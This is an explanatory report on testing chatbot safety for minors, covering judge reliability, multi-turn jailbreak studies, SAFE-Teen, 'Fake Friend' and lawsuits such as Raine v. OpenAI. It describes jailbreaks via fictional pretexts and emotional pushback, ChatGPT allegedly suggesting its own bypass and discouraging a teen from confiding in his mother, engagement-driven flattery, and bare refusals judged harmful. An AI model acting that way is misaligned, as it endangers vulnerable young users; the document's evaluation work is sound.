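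Automated judges can produce very different results. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people check two judges on replies from five models. Llama Guard's false-alarm rate was 60% on one DeepSeek model and zero on GPT-4.1-mini. When the researchers tested GPT-5 with an older collection of jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 0.6% according to Llama Guard and 51.9% according to GPT-4o mini. Those results can't support a conclusion about GPT-5 without human labels.

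*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with more than 6,000 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance, depending on the model, the type of attack and the subject. The sample contained only replies that another judge had flagged, which are harder to classify than replies from ordinary use. The judges' mistakes also inflated the measured success of attacks that generate many candidate answers, because each extra answer is another chance for a judge to label a harmless answer harmful.

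Judges can miss failures too. Two physicians labelled 400 of the conversations in Jamil and Schmitt's test and found an unsafe reply in 70.5% of them, while the judge flagged one in 66.0%. The judge still agreed with the physicians on 94.3% of individual replies, so a judge can do well when it has a narrow, detailed definition to apply.

### Single-turn and multi-turn tests compared

*MultiBreak* is a collection of 10,389 multi-turn jailbreaks, each with two to six user messages, covering 2,665 harmful requests. Song and colleagues trained models to write the jailbreaks, tried them on several other models and kept those that usually worked. Their attack success rate is the share of jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer on the first attempt.

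They compared these multi-turn jailbreaks with single-message ones that a different system generated for the same requests. The multi-turn versions succeeded more often, and the gap widened with the number of turns. For the kinds of request where single messages worked least well, six-turn versions raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of multi-turn attacks because Song and colleagues selected multi-turn jailbreaks that had worked but did not select the single messages in the same way. A smaller experiment offers a fairer comparison because it used unfiltered conversations, which the trained models wrote for 50 new requests.

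| Model | One message | 2–6 user messages | 7–10 user messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Multi-turn attacks still succeeded more often on all three models, but only by 3 to 13 percentage points, and the longest attacks were not always the most successful. The test used 50 requests, so a single-message success rate of 8% is only four successes. The single messages were also plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so some of the remaining gap may come from the persuasive wording of the longer versions.

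A single-turn test can therefore miss weaknesses that a few more messages would expose. *MultiBreak* does not show how much of the difference comes from the extra turns, and its scripts are too short to show what happens after dozens of replies.

### Results for current commercial chatbots

The test by Liao, Lim and colleagues is the closest of these to what consumers use. They held 960 conversations through the public versions of six products in mid-2026. The judge found at least one harmful behaviour in 46.7% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 5 and 48.3% of those with GPT-5.5, and five or more instances in 10.0% and 16.7% respectively. The proportion with five or more was 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and ranged from 76.7% to 92.5% for the companion apps Replika and Character.AI.

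The lower threshold is particularly sensitive to judge error. If each conversation had 20 replies, a judge that wrongly flagged 3% of safe replies would find a problem in about 46% of safe conversations. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but nobody measured the judge's errors against human labels. The gap between Claude and the companion apps on the higher threshold is probably too large to be an artefact. The results do not include a safe-response rate for each turn, so they cannot show whether any product became less safe as the conversation continued.

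*CompanionSafe* covers some newer models, which played companion characters through the API. The share of conversations containing a failure rose from 1.24% with one reply to 5.39% with seven for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 3.49% to 8.12% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Luna's risk of failure stayed at 1.24% per reply, about 8.4% of seven-reply conversations would contain a failure, so its increase is not evidence that its safeguards weakened as conversations went on. Differences in difficulty between the scenarios could still be hiding some weakening.

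Huang and colleagues tested the most recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, for harmful social behaviour such as flattery or failing to disclose that they are AI. Violations were more common in conversations of two to five turns than in replies to opening messages. The longer conversations contained different requests from the opening messages, so the difference does not measure the effect of length. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra had the lowest violation rates in both sets.

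A good result on one kind of harm is weak evidence of safety on another. Grok 4.3 was the safest of the eight models in Jamil and Schmitt's medication test, with an unsafe reply in 35.6% of conversations, compared with 97.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the simulated suicidal crises, Grok was the most harmful of the four general-purpose chatbots. The medication test used the API and the crisis test used the public product, which may explain part of the difference.

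## How to test a chatbot's protection of minors

To test how well a chatbot protects minors, a tester can follow the procedure in the previous section but has to change what counts as an unsafe reply, how the simulated user behaves and what information the service has about the user's age.

### Which replies count as harmful

Some replies are harmful only because of the user's age. A chatbot can reasonably list cocktails or take part in a romantic role-play when the user is an adult, but not when the user is 13. Some risky subjects should still be open to minors. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, question whether a children's safety test should flag a question about what happens when someone drinks too much at a party. A teenager might need the answer to look after a friend.

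A chatbot can also fail a minor by leaving something out. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 criteria, developed with 12 clinicians, for conversations with 13- to 17-year-olds. Fourteen deal with acute danger, such as suicide, abuse and eating disorders. Six cover medical and therapeutic limits, such as not diagnosing the user, and two cover romance and emotional dependence. If a teenager is in immediate danger of suicide, for example, the chatbot's next reply must point them to emergency help, and later replies must keep urging them to use it. A chatbot that waits several messages does not get a full pass, even if nothing it wrote in between was objectionable.

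Many safety tests count any refusal as a success. Cha and colleagues showed chatbot replies to 19 American practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. The practitioners consistently saw bare refusals as harmful. One called refusal "a missed opportunity". Another warned that a child who has always heard that there is nobody to lean on would take a refusal as confirmation. The practitioners wanted the reply to at least give the child another way to find support.

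Longer and friendlier replies also had serious faults. When a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, one chatbot supplied the ideas and ignored the age gap. Others told children to confide in a parent who might be the source of the danger. The practitioners thought younger children would give up on a long reply. One expected a child who did not see a relationship as abusive would never call a sexual assault hotline. The practitioners preferred replies that asked about the situation, put the most useful step first and led the child to a trustworthy adult.

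Cha and colleagues distinguish surface-level safety, which means avoiding prohibited content, from practical safety, which depends on whether a reply is likely to leave the young person better or worse off. Practical safety is the better standard but is harder to score. The practitioners disagreed about some replies, including one that told a child to talk to their mother. A tester can avoid some of these disputes by specifying in each scenario which adults are safe to approach. Because the practitioners saw only single replies, their views on how a chatbot should handle a child who keeps refusing help are less certain.

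### Choosing the personas

The simulated users should include children below the official minimum age. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit, surveyed a nationally representative group of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 65% of them had used AI in their free time. This included 77% of the teenagers and nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. Nearly half of the teenagers and about a quarter of the younger children used AI at least once a week.

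Use rose with age, from 36% of nine-year-olds to 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds. If the sample was spread evenly across ages, there were about 135 respondents of each age, so each figure could be off by about eight percentage points.

Pew Research Center (2026) found that about three in ten American teenagers use chatbots daily, and that the most common purposes are searching for information and getting help with schoolwork. But NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that young people also turn to them when stressed, lonely or anxious. A study by McBain and colleagues, cited by Mock and colleagues, found that nearly one in five American teenagers and young adults use AI for mental health advice. A realistic persona might therefore start with homework and mention a problem much later. In one of the SAFE-Teen conversations, a simulated 14-year-old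 had started using the chatbot for homework ten months earlier and had talked to it every night since.

A teenager can be a persistent user without a polished jailbreak. They may reword a request after a refusal, plead, or accuse the chatbot of pushing them away. They may also hint at a danger without naming it, or refuse all the outside help the chatbot suggests. Many adolescents fear that a professional will tell their parents what they say, so a test in which the teenager always agrees to see a counsellor would be too easy.

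Testers rarely use real teenagers because exposing a suicidal child to a chatbot that may encourage them would be indefensible. Cha and colleagues describe other obstacles that apply even to less dangerous research. Studies of minors often need parental consent, which tends to exclude those at highest risk, and children may hide sensitive facts if they doubt their answers will stay confidential.

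Instead of real teenagers, testers can use adult researchers or language models that simulate teenagers. An adult can open an account with a child's date of birth and test the whole product, but can hold only a limited number of conversations. A language model can hold tens of thousands, but usually through an API that bypasses account-level protections. Both may write too much like adults, so a chatbot that could recognize a real teenager by their writing style might miss an imitation.

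### "Fake Friend" and the 53% figure

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used both accounts and an API in an early test, *Fake Friend* (August 2025). Its researchers opened three free ChatGPT accounts, each registered to a 13-year-old. One persona was suicidal, one was fixated on losing weight and one was curious about alcohol and drugs. From each account, the researchers worked through 20 prepared prompts in up to two hours, sometimes accepting ChatGPT's offers to continue. When it refused, they found they could get past this easily with a simple claim about why they wanted the information.

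In these chats, 45 of the 60 prompts (75%) drew a harmful answer. The widely reported figure of 53% comes from a separate run, in which the researchers sent each of the 60 prompts through the API 20 times. They labelled the 1,200 replies by hand, with a second researcher checking, and judged 638 of them harmful.

The API requests did not come from a 13-year-old's account, and only one of the 60 prompts gave an age, although several mentioned school or parents. The 53% figure therefore mainly describes how GPT-4o, the model tested, answered someone of unknown age. The account chats are better evidence about minors, because the account listed a child's date of birth and ChatGPT still gave harmful answers. O'Brien and Ortutay reviewed more than three hours of the chats for the Associated Press and reported in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025)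 that ChatGPT did not appear to take the date of birth into account.

The average also obscures a sharp division between prompts. Through the API, only 36 of the 60 prompts drew any harmful replies, and 638 of their 720 replies (89%) were harmful. The other 24 drew none in 20 attempts each. A teenager would therefore have gained very little by repeating a prompt in new chats. In the account chats, where the researchers could continue after a refusal, at least nine more prompts drew a harmful answer. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that the consumer product's system prompt may have made ChatGPT more compliant, but the researchers' persistence is at least as plausible an explanation.

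The result also depends on the mix of prompts, which ranged from requests for plainly dangerous material to questions that a school health lesson might cover. The researchers counted a reply as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, reports that 44% of replies to the self-harm persona's prompts were counted as harmful. The times in the researchers' report, such as 65 minutes to a suicide plan, are much less informative, because the researchers chose when to make each request.

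O'Brien and Ortutay found that ChatGPT usually gave a warning before the harmful material and often shared helpful information such as a crisis hotline. A test that checked only for warnings or hotline numbers would have passed many of these replies.

OpenAI did not directly address the findings, but told the Associated Press that it was still working on how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations and that some conversations start harmless and then shift. The test came a year before OpenAI began rolling out the teen version of ChatGPT, which Common Sense Media has since audited, so the test's numbers should not be applied to the current product.

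### Twenty-five chatbots in simulated crises

"Fake Friend" covered only ChatGPT. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 of the most visited consumer chatbots, including 10 general assistants and 15 companion chatbots. It excluded chatbots with pornographic content and those built specifically for mental health.

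One investigator played a teenager in three situations adapted from medical training cases on suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. The investigator tried each situation once with each chatbot, for 75 conversations in all. Two paediatricians then graded the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them, and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Share of conversations in which the chatbot | General assistants (30 conversations) | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) |
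|---|---|---|
| Responded appropriately | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Showed empathy | 93.3% | 42.2% |
| Recognized the need for further care | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |

The percentages for appropriateness and empathy count only conversations given the top grade. Companion chatbots did worse even on empathy, supposedly their strength. Both kinds of chatbot recognized the need for care more often than they told the teenager where to get it, so a test should score recognition and referral separately.

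The 45 companion conversations came from only 15 products, so they are not fully independent, but the gap between the two groups is too wide for that to matter much. Comparisons between individual chatbots would be far weaker, because each chatbot had only one conversation per situation and a single unlucky reply could change its result by a third.

Nine of the 15 companion chatbots set a minimum age of 18, so their developers could argue that the test involved users they do not allow. But only a third of the 15 had any age check, and Brewster and colleagues counted entering a date of birth as a check.

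Brewster cautioned in Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* that the study did not compare the chatbots with clinicians. The study therefore cannot show how a teenager would have done with a doctor or with nobody to talk to. The tests ended in July 2025, before most of the models now in use were released.

### SAFE-Teen

SAFE-Teen is the most detailed of these tests. Mock and colleagues used APIs to test 17 current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. They counted 18 chatbots because they tested one model at two settings.

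Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, some based on real cases with identifying details removed. They specified each teenager's age, background and available support, what the teenager wanted from the chat, and which facts would come out later. GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, adapting each message to the chatbot's last reply.

The researchers then varied the teenager's behaviour. When the chatbot set a limit, they copied the conversation and continued each copy separately. The teenager accepted the limit in one copy, reworded the request in another, and used emotional pressure to keep asking in a third. The researchers also copied the conversation when the chatbot suggested outside help, which the teenager accepted or declined, and when it asked about something the teenager had not yet revealed. This produced 983 variants of the scenarios and 32,555 conversations.

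The researchers ran every test with and without a teen-aware system prompt. The prompt gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and instructed the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, and avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence. The table shows failure rates across all 18 chatbots. The first two figures in the middle column are calculated from the published counts.

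| Area | Failure rate without the teen-aware prompt | Failure rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Acute danger | 37.1% | 24.5% |
| Medical and therapeutic limits | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Romance and emotional dependence | 51.8% | 14.3% |
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |

These rates are higher than the share of individual conversations that fail a criterion, because Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of about nine variants. If a chatbot had an independent 5% chance of failing in each of nine variants, it would fail at least one of them 37% of the time. In the comparison between accepting and declining help, where each version counted separately, the failure rates without the prompt were only 19.9% and 23.7%. The stricter count helps developers check whether a safeguard holds whatever the teenager does, but it overstates the risk in any one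 chat.

A prompt telling the chatbot that it was talking to a teenager lowered every model's failure rate, though by very different amounts. Without the prompt, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With it, they ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 at its higher setting to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The prompt worked best against behaviour it explicitly forbade. But chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases, with or without the prompt. Common Sense Media (2025) also found that chatbots missed warning signs spread across a conversation.

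### What happened when the teenager pushed back

In one published conversation, a 16-year-old who has nightmares asks whether they have post-traumatic stress disorder. Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the teen-aware prompt, answers that it can't diagnose anyone. Like Ben in the bookshop example, the teenager just keeps asking, and complains that the chatbot is sending them away. The chatbot apologizes, offers a guess, backs away from it and then, in its seventh reply, tells them that the disorder is likely.

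Without the teen-aware prompt, emotional pressure raised failure rates by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points on three criteria, in more than 80% of the chatbots. With the prompt, failure rates still rose, but by less.

| Criterion | Rise in failures after pushback, without the prompt | Rise with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with substance misuse | 11.9 points | 4.0 points |
| Diagnosing a mental health condition | 11.8 points | 9.9 points |
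| Giving personal medication advice | 9.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Diagnosing a physical condition | 7.3 points | 4.5 points |

Because the copies share the same conversation up to the teenager's response, neither the scenario nor the earlier history can explain the difference. But the rise does not prove that each refusal was weaker than the last, because a teenager who pushes back gives the chatbot more chances to fail than one who accepts the limit and stops asking. Comparing emotional pressure with the same number of calm requests would separate the effect of the pressure from the effect of asking repeatedly. The test also includes only conversations in which the chatbot set a limit, so it leaves out those in which the chatbot gave a diagnosis straight away.

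A teenager's refusal of outside help had its largest effect on emotional dependence, where failures rose by 17.6 percentage points without the prompt but only 1.6 with it. The reasoning that nine of the chatbots wrote before replying partly explains this. When that reasoning identified a risk but deliberately skipped or delayed a required step, it was almost always because the teenager had already refused help. Replies failed 58% of the time when the reasoning identified the risk but did not plan every required step, compared with 14% when it planned them all. The cases with complete plans may have been easier, so better planning would not necessarily cut failures by that much.

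Repeated requests do not always succeed. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (2025) describes two chatbots that, when asked repeatedly about losing weight quickly, acknowledged the teenager's feelings and explained why rapid weight loss was not recommended. This kind of refusal is also closer to what the practitioners wanted than a bare refusal.

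Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the SAFE-Teen conversations, including its own. On 30 of them, it matched the majority view of three clinicians in 91% of ratings, but most of those ratings only recorded that a criterion did not apply. For the 58 replies that both the clinicians and the judge scored, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clinicians often disagreed with one another, for example about how actively a chatbot should ask about risks the teenager had not raised. Any single failure rate is therefore uncertain. The comparison between a teenager who accepts a limit and one who pushes back is more reliable, as long as the judge makes similar errors in both cases.

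### From test scores to real teenagers

One harmful reply shows that a safeguard can fail, and repeated runs show how often it fails under a particular script. To estimate how often real teenagers encounter the failure, a tester would also need to know how often the scripted situation comes up in their conversations.

A chatbot's test score doesn't show how often it will miss signs of suicide risk in real use, because that also depends on how often the signs appear. If a chatbot misses half of all indirect signs and one teenage conversation in 500 contains such a sign, it will miss one in every 1,000 conversations. If one conversation in 50 does, it will miss one in every 100. Surveys don't show how often warning signs appear in young people's messages, because they only cover what young people use chatbots for.

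The scripts can also overstate the risk, because API tests leave out filters and account limits that might have stopped a harmful reply. They can understate it too, because 20 exchanges are a poor substitute for months of nightly conversation with memory turned on. Mock and colleagues had clinicians, but no adolescents, check whether the simulated teenagers sounded realistic.

Developers have the conversations needed for a better estimate. OpenAI could take the forecasts described earlier, which it makes from real ChatGPT conversations, and report them separately for users it believes to be under 18. That would show roughly how often minors receive replies that break its rules, though it would miss minors the service mistakes for adults.

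Even that would not show whether the safeguards protect anyone. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that researchers had evaluated few of the protections they proposed. The existing evaluations often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm. For instance, a chatbot may give the right hotline number every time without anyone knowing whether teenagers call it. Finding out would require following real users with their consent, and those at highest risk are the hardest to recruit.

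## How to judge a case in which a minor was harmed

A tester can judge a safeguard by its effect alone. A court, or a company reviewing its own product after a death, also has to decide who was responsible and whether the chatbot contributed to the harm. It can work through six questions:

1. What did the user intend at each point?
2. What did each refusal contain, and what did the chatbot answer afterwards?
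3. Did the chatbot itself suggest a way round its refusal?
4. What did the company's systems flag, and what happened next?
5. What else was happening in the user's life?
6. Could the company have foreseen this use?

The transcript should answer the first three and the company's logs the fourth. The last two need evidence from outside the conversation.

The best-documented case is Raine v. OpenAI. Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their fullest account is in the *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025.

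According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI objected in its 25 November answer that the parents quoted only selected excerpts, and it has given the court the full transcripts under seal. For now, outsiders can compare only two partial accounts.

### What Adam Raine intended

OpenAI argues that Adam deliberately worked around ChatGPT's safeguards by disguising why he was asking. Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide* reports that the company points to his claim that he was asking on behalf of a fictional character. The parents' complaint also quotes a claim of this kind, so the two sides disagree about how much it explains.

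Adam hid nothing in most of the messages his parents quote. In December 2024 he told ChatGPT that he found the possibility of suicide calming, and by late March he was describing attempts soon after he had made them. He also wrote that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plans and stop him. His parents allege that ChatGPT urged him to keep the evidence out of sight.

Over the seven months of conversation, Adam seems to have wanted information at some points and someone to intervene at others, so "circumvention" is a poor description of the whole. A reviewer should record the user's apparent intention at each turn and link a pretext only to the answers that depended on it. In the exchange about the fictional character, Adam behaved like Ben in the bookshop example.

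### The refusals and the answers that followed

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). His parents acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes suggested he get help, but they allege that it also gave him detailed information about suicide methods and kept answering when he asked for more.

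Both accounts can be true. The number of referrals does not show what the surrounding answers contained, and in the "Fake Friend" tests ChatGPT also tended to warn the user before giving harmful material. Three counts would be more useful: how many requests for dangerous information ChatGPT refused, how many of those it still refused after the next message, and how many harmful answers it gave without any refusal. The full transcripts should provide all three.

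The parents' complaint leaves out the text of an important refusal. In the exchange about the fictional character, from around 21 March 2025, it quotes Adam's question and ChatGPT's eventual answer, but replaces the refusal in between with a bracketed note that ChatGPT initially resisted and provided crisis resources. The missing text could help either side. A clear and firm refusal would support OpenAI's argument that Adam knew he was getting round a safeguard, though it would also show how easily the safeguard failed. A vague refusal might have invited the explanation he gave.

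The last conversation is more damaging to OpenAI, if the quotations are fair. By then Adam had dropped any pretext and told ChatGPT what he was preparing. It allegedly replied, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it," and then told him that his preparations could work.

### Whether the chatbot suggested the way round

The parents allege that ChatGPT gave Adam the idea of claiming a fictional purpose. It had offered to help with the subject if his questions were for a piece of writing, and said it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. ChatGPT refused his next question, then answered after he said he was asking about a character.

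If that sequence is accurate, OpenAI's main example of circumvention began with an offer from its own product. The parents say the product taught Adam to defeat the safeguards. Nothing in the exchange shows that OpenAI designed the model to do this, and the offer may simply reflect a general tendency to help the many people who write about suicide. But it still showed a suicidal teenager which explanation was likely to get past the safeguards.

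Reviewers should read the messages before a refusal as closely as the refusal. Testers can also check whether a chatbot tells the user which purpose it would accept and then accepts the user's claim to have that purpose. Taking the user's word is helpful on most subjects. When the subject is suicide, a novelist rarely needs instructions accurate enough to follow, so a chatbot can help with the scene without giving them to a reader in crisis.

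### What OpenAI's systems flagged

According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. His parents allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, even though ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text.

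The weekly increase is more informative than any single score. The last photograph Adam sent, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm despite the months of messages before it. A novelist or a worried friend could set off a few flags, but a steep rise over four months on a 16-year-old's account is the sort of pattern account review is supposed to catch.

These figures need checking. The parents present them as records that OpenAI's systems made in real time, but they also cite the Moderation API, a scoring tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers. If their lawyers ran the messages through that tool after his death, the scores show only what OpenAI could have detected. Establishing what the company detected at the time, and whether anyone looked at the account, would require its own logs.

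### What else was happening in his life

In its defence, OpenAI points out that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that he told it he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. His parents' complaint also contains evidence of earlier difficulties: a message in which he wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and another about the recent deaths of his dog and grandmother.

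This history makes it harder to show that ChatGPT caused his death, but does not rule that out. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so it need not have been the only cause. A teenager with a long history of suicidal thoughts is also the kind of user that self-harm safeguards are meant to protect.

The chats may have caused some of his isolation. His parents allege that ChatGPT told him it was wise, for the time being, not to open up to his mother. They report that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The growing use could have made his condition worse, or he could have turned to ChatGPT more because he was getting worse. Medical and school records, friends' recollections and messages on other services could help distinguish between these possibilities, especially if they date from before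 September 2024.

### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen it

In its answer, OpenAI calls the use "unforeseeable", according to PC Gamer, and cites rules that forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. But those rules show that OpenAI had thought of this use, as do the instructions it had written for the model on how to handle these conversations.

The parents allege that OpenAI weakened these instructions twice. Until May 2024, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse self-harm content. OpenAI then told it to give users a space to feel heard and not to leave the conversation. In February 2025, the company removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked the model to take extra care instead.

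The parents say OpenAI made both changes to keep people using ChatGPT, but the changes alone are not enough to show that motive. The practitioners interviewed by Cha and colleagues saw bare refusals to distressed children as harmful, so OpenAI could have had a respectable reason for abandoning such refusals. A more convincing complaint is that the new rules were hard to reconcile, because the model had to stay in the conversation and assume good intentions while avoiding any help with self-harm.

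It is less clear whether OpenAI knew how often its safeguards would fail. The parents cite its safety report for GPT-5, in which GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in a single-message test and 73.5% in a multi-turn test. The two tests probably also differed in difficulty. OpenAI published the report in August 2025, four months after Adam died, so the scores show that the company could have measured the weakness earlier, but not that it did. OpenAI's statement that month about safeguards weakening in long conversations also doesn't establish whether the company knew before he died. A court would need to see internal test results from before April 2025.

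It is easier to foresee that some users will be at risk than to recognize a particular user who is. In a Florida lawsuit over a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would have difficulty making that argument about Adam, who allegedly told ChatGPT repeatedly about his suicide plans and attempts.

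### Whether getting round a safeguard shifts responsibility

OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's consent. They also forbid bypassing safeguards and warn against treating ChatGPT as the only source of truth. The company argues that Adam broke the rules. In Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide*, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, accuses OpenAI of shifting blame onto the teenager and says Adam used ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to behave.

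OpenAI's position has some merit in general. Novelists, nurses and bereaved relatives have good reasons to discuss suicide, and a chatbot cannot verify who they are. If someone used an elaborate deception to get past a sound safeguard, it would seem harsh to hold the developer fully responsible.

The alleged facts are very different from that. Adam allegedly changed the answer with one short claim, which ChatGPT had suggested, and the model had months of evidence about why he was really asking. A self-harm safeguard that works only for people who accept the first refusal doesn't protect many of those who need it most.

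American courts seem increasingly willing to examine such details. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes rulings in which courts considered a product's particular features, warnings, default settings and safeguards, as well as foreseeable misuse and alternative designs. Under that approach, Adam's breach of the terms would not end the case, because the court would also ask whether OpenAI could reasonably have built a safeguard that kept working.

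An expert could narrow the dispute by rerunning the disputed turn many times, with and without the fictional pretext, using the same version of GPT-4o, the same instructions and Adam's stored memory. If the harmful answer appeared about as often without the pretext, the circumvention contributed little. There is already some reason to expect this result, since the parents quote detailed information that ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam before he claimed any fictional purpose.

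### Where the case stands

No public ruling has settled these questions. Judge Stephen Murphy combined the Raines' case with 11 others against OpenAI in February 2026 (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The judge paused all 12 cases until the combined proceeding had its own trial judge, and the pause stopped the parties from filing motions about evidence.

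Two of the eight cases in the original request concerned minors, Adam and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The proceeding later grew to 19 lawsuits (Lanier Law Firm, *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*). On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

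### Garcia v. Character.AI: attachment without a bypass

A defence that the user had bypassed the safeguards would have helped little in Garcia v. Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with fictional companions. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that Sewell had become deeply attached to the character, and that it had presented itself as a romantic partner and taken part in sexual conversations.

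She alleged that the product's ordinary behaviour was dangerous, so her case did not depend on Sewell having tricked the chatbot. The example of Carla, who never asked for the ending of the book, is similar. Such a case may include few refusals, so a reviewer should look instead at how the character responded when the child mentioned distress, tried to end a chat or talked about other people. The reviewer should also find out what the company did to keep children away from romantic characters.

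In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, reached a settlement in principle with Garcia and several other families. The agreement came before a trial, so no jury decided whether the attachment had contributed to Sewell's death.

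### The Habib complaint and the state lawsuits

The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, made a similar claim against OpenAI after his death, in a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. According to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them with another firm, ChatGPT drew him without prompting into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. The family's lawyers say he was healthy and had no history of mental illness, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. They do not allege that he bypassed any safeguards.

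Mathias's father, Charbel Habib, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That count is weak evidence, because any conversation about Greek ethics might include those words. The case depends much more on whether ChatGPT connected the idea of a good life with death, and on how it responded if Mathias did.

The length of the conversations also matters. Charbel Habib refers to "a few conversations" over three months, while one of the family's lawyers refers to months of them. Safeguard erosion could explain the harmful replies if they came late in very long chats, but not if they came near the beginning, in which case the fault would lie in how ChatGPT handled the subject from the start.

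On the day the family sued, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight lawsuits share lawyers and large identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They allege that ChatGPT has promoted or assisted suicide and violence, or failed to discourage them. Their main argument about extended use is that OpenAI uses flattery and imitated emotion to keep people engaged and dependent.

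Some of the complaints add that ChatGPT's safeguards are easy to bypass. The states treat this as evidence that the company's safety claims were false, whereas OpenAI cites Adam's bypass in the Raine case as a reason not to hold it liable. The states may also have less to prove about causation, since a claim about misleading the public does not generally require proof that a chatbot caused a particular death.

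The accusations remain unproven. In response to an earlier investigation by several states, OpenAI said ChatGPT now had more protections for minors and directed people in difficulty to outside help (Fortune, 2026). Improvements made since 2025 matter to today's users, but they cannot show how ChatGPT responded to Adam. States have continued to sue, and in November Oregon filed a $2 billion lawsuit alleging that poor age checks and parental controls had contributed to a school shooting in British Columbia, according to EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026).

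### How minors come upon bypasses, and the harms they describe

A minor can find a bypass on a forum or Discord server, but may not need to. The adult novices studied by Yu and colleagues invented pretexts without seeing examples, and a teenager could do the same. In Adam's case, the chatbot allegedly supplied the idea for a pretext. Little is known about how often each of these happens.

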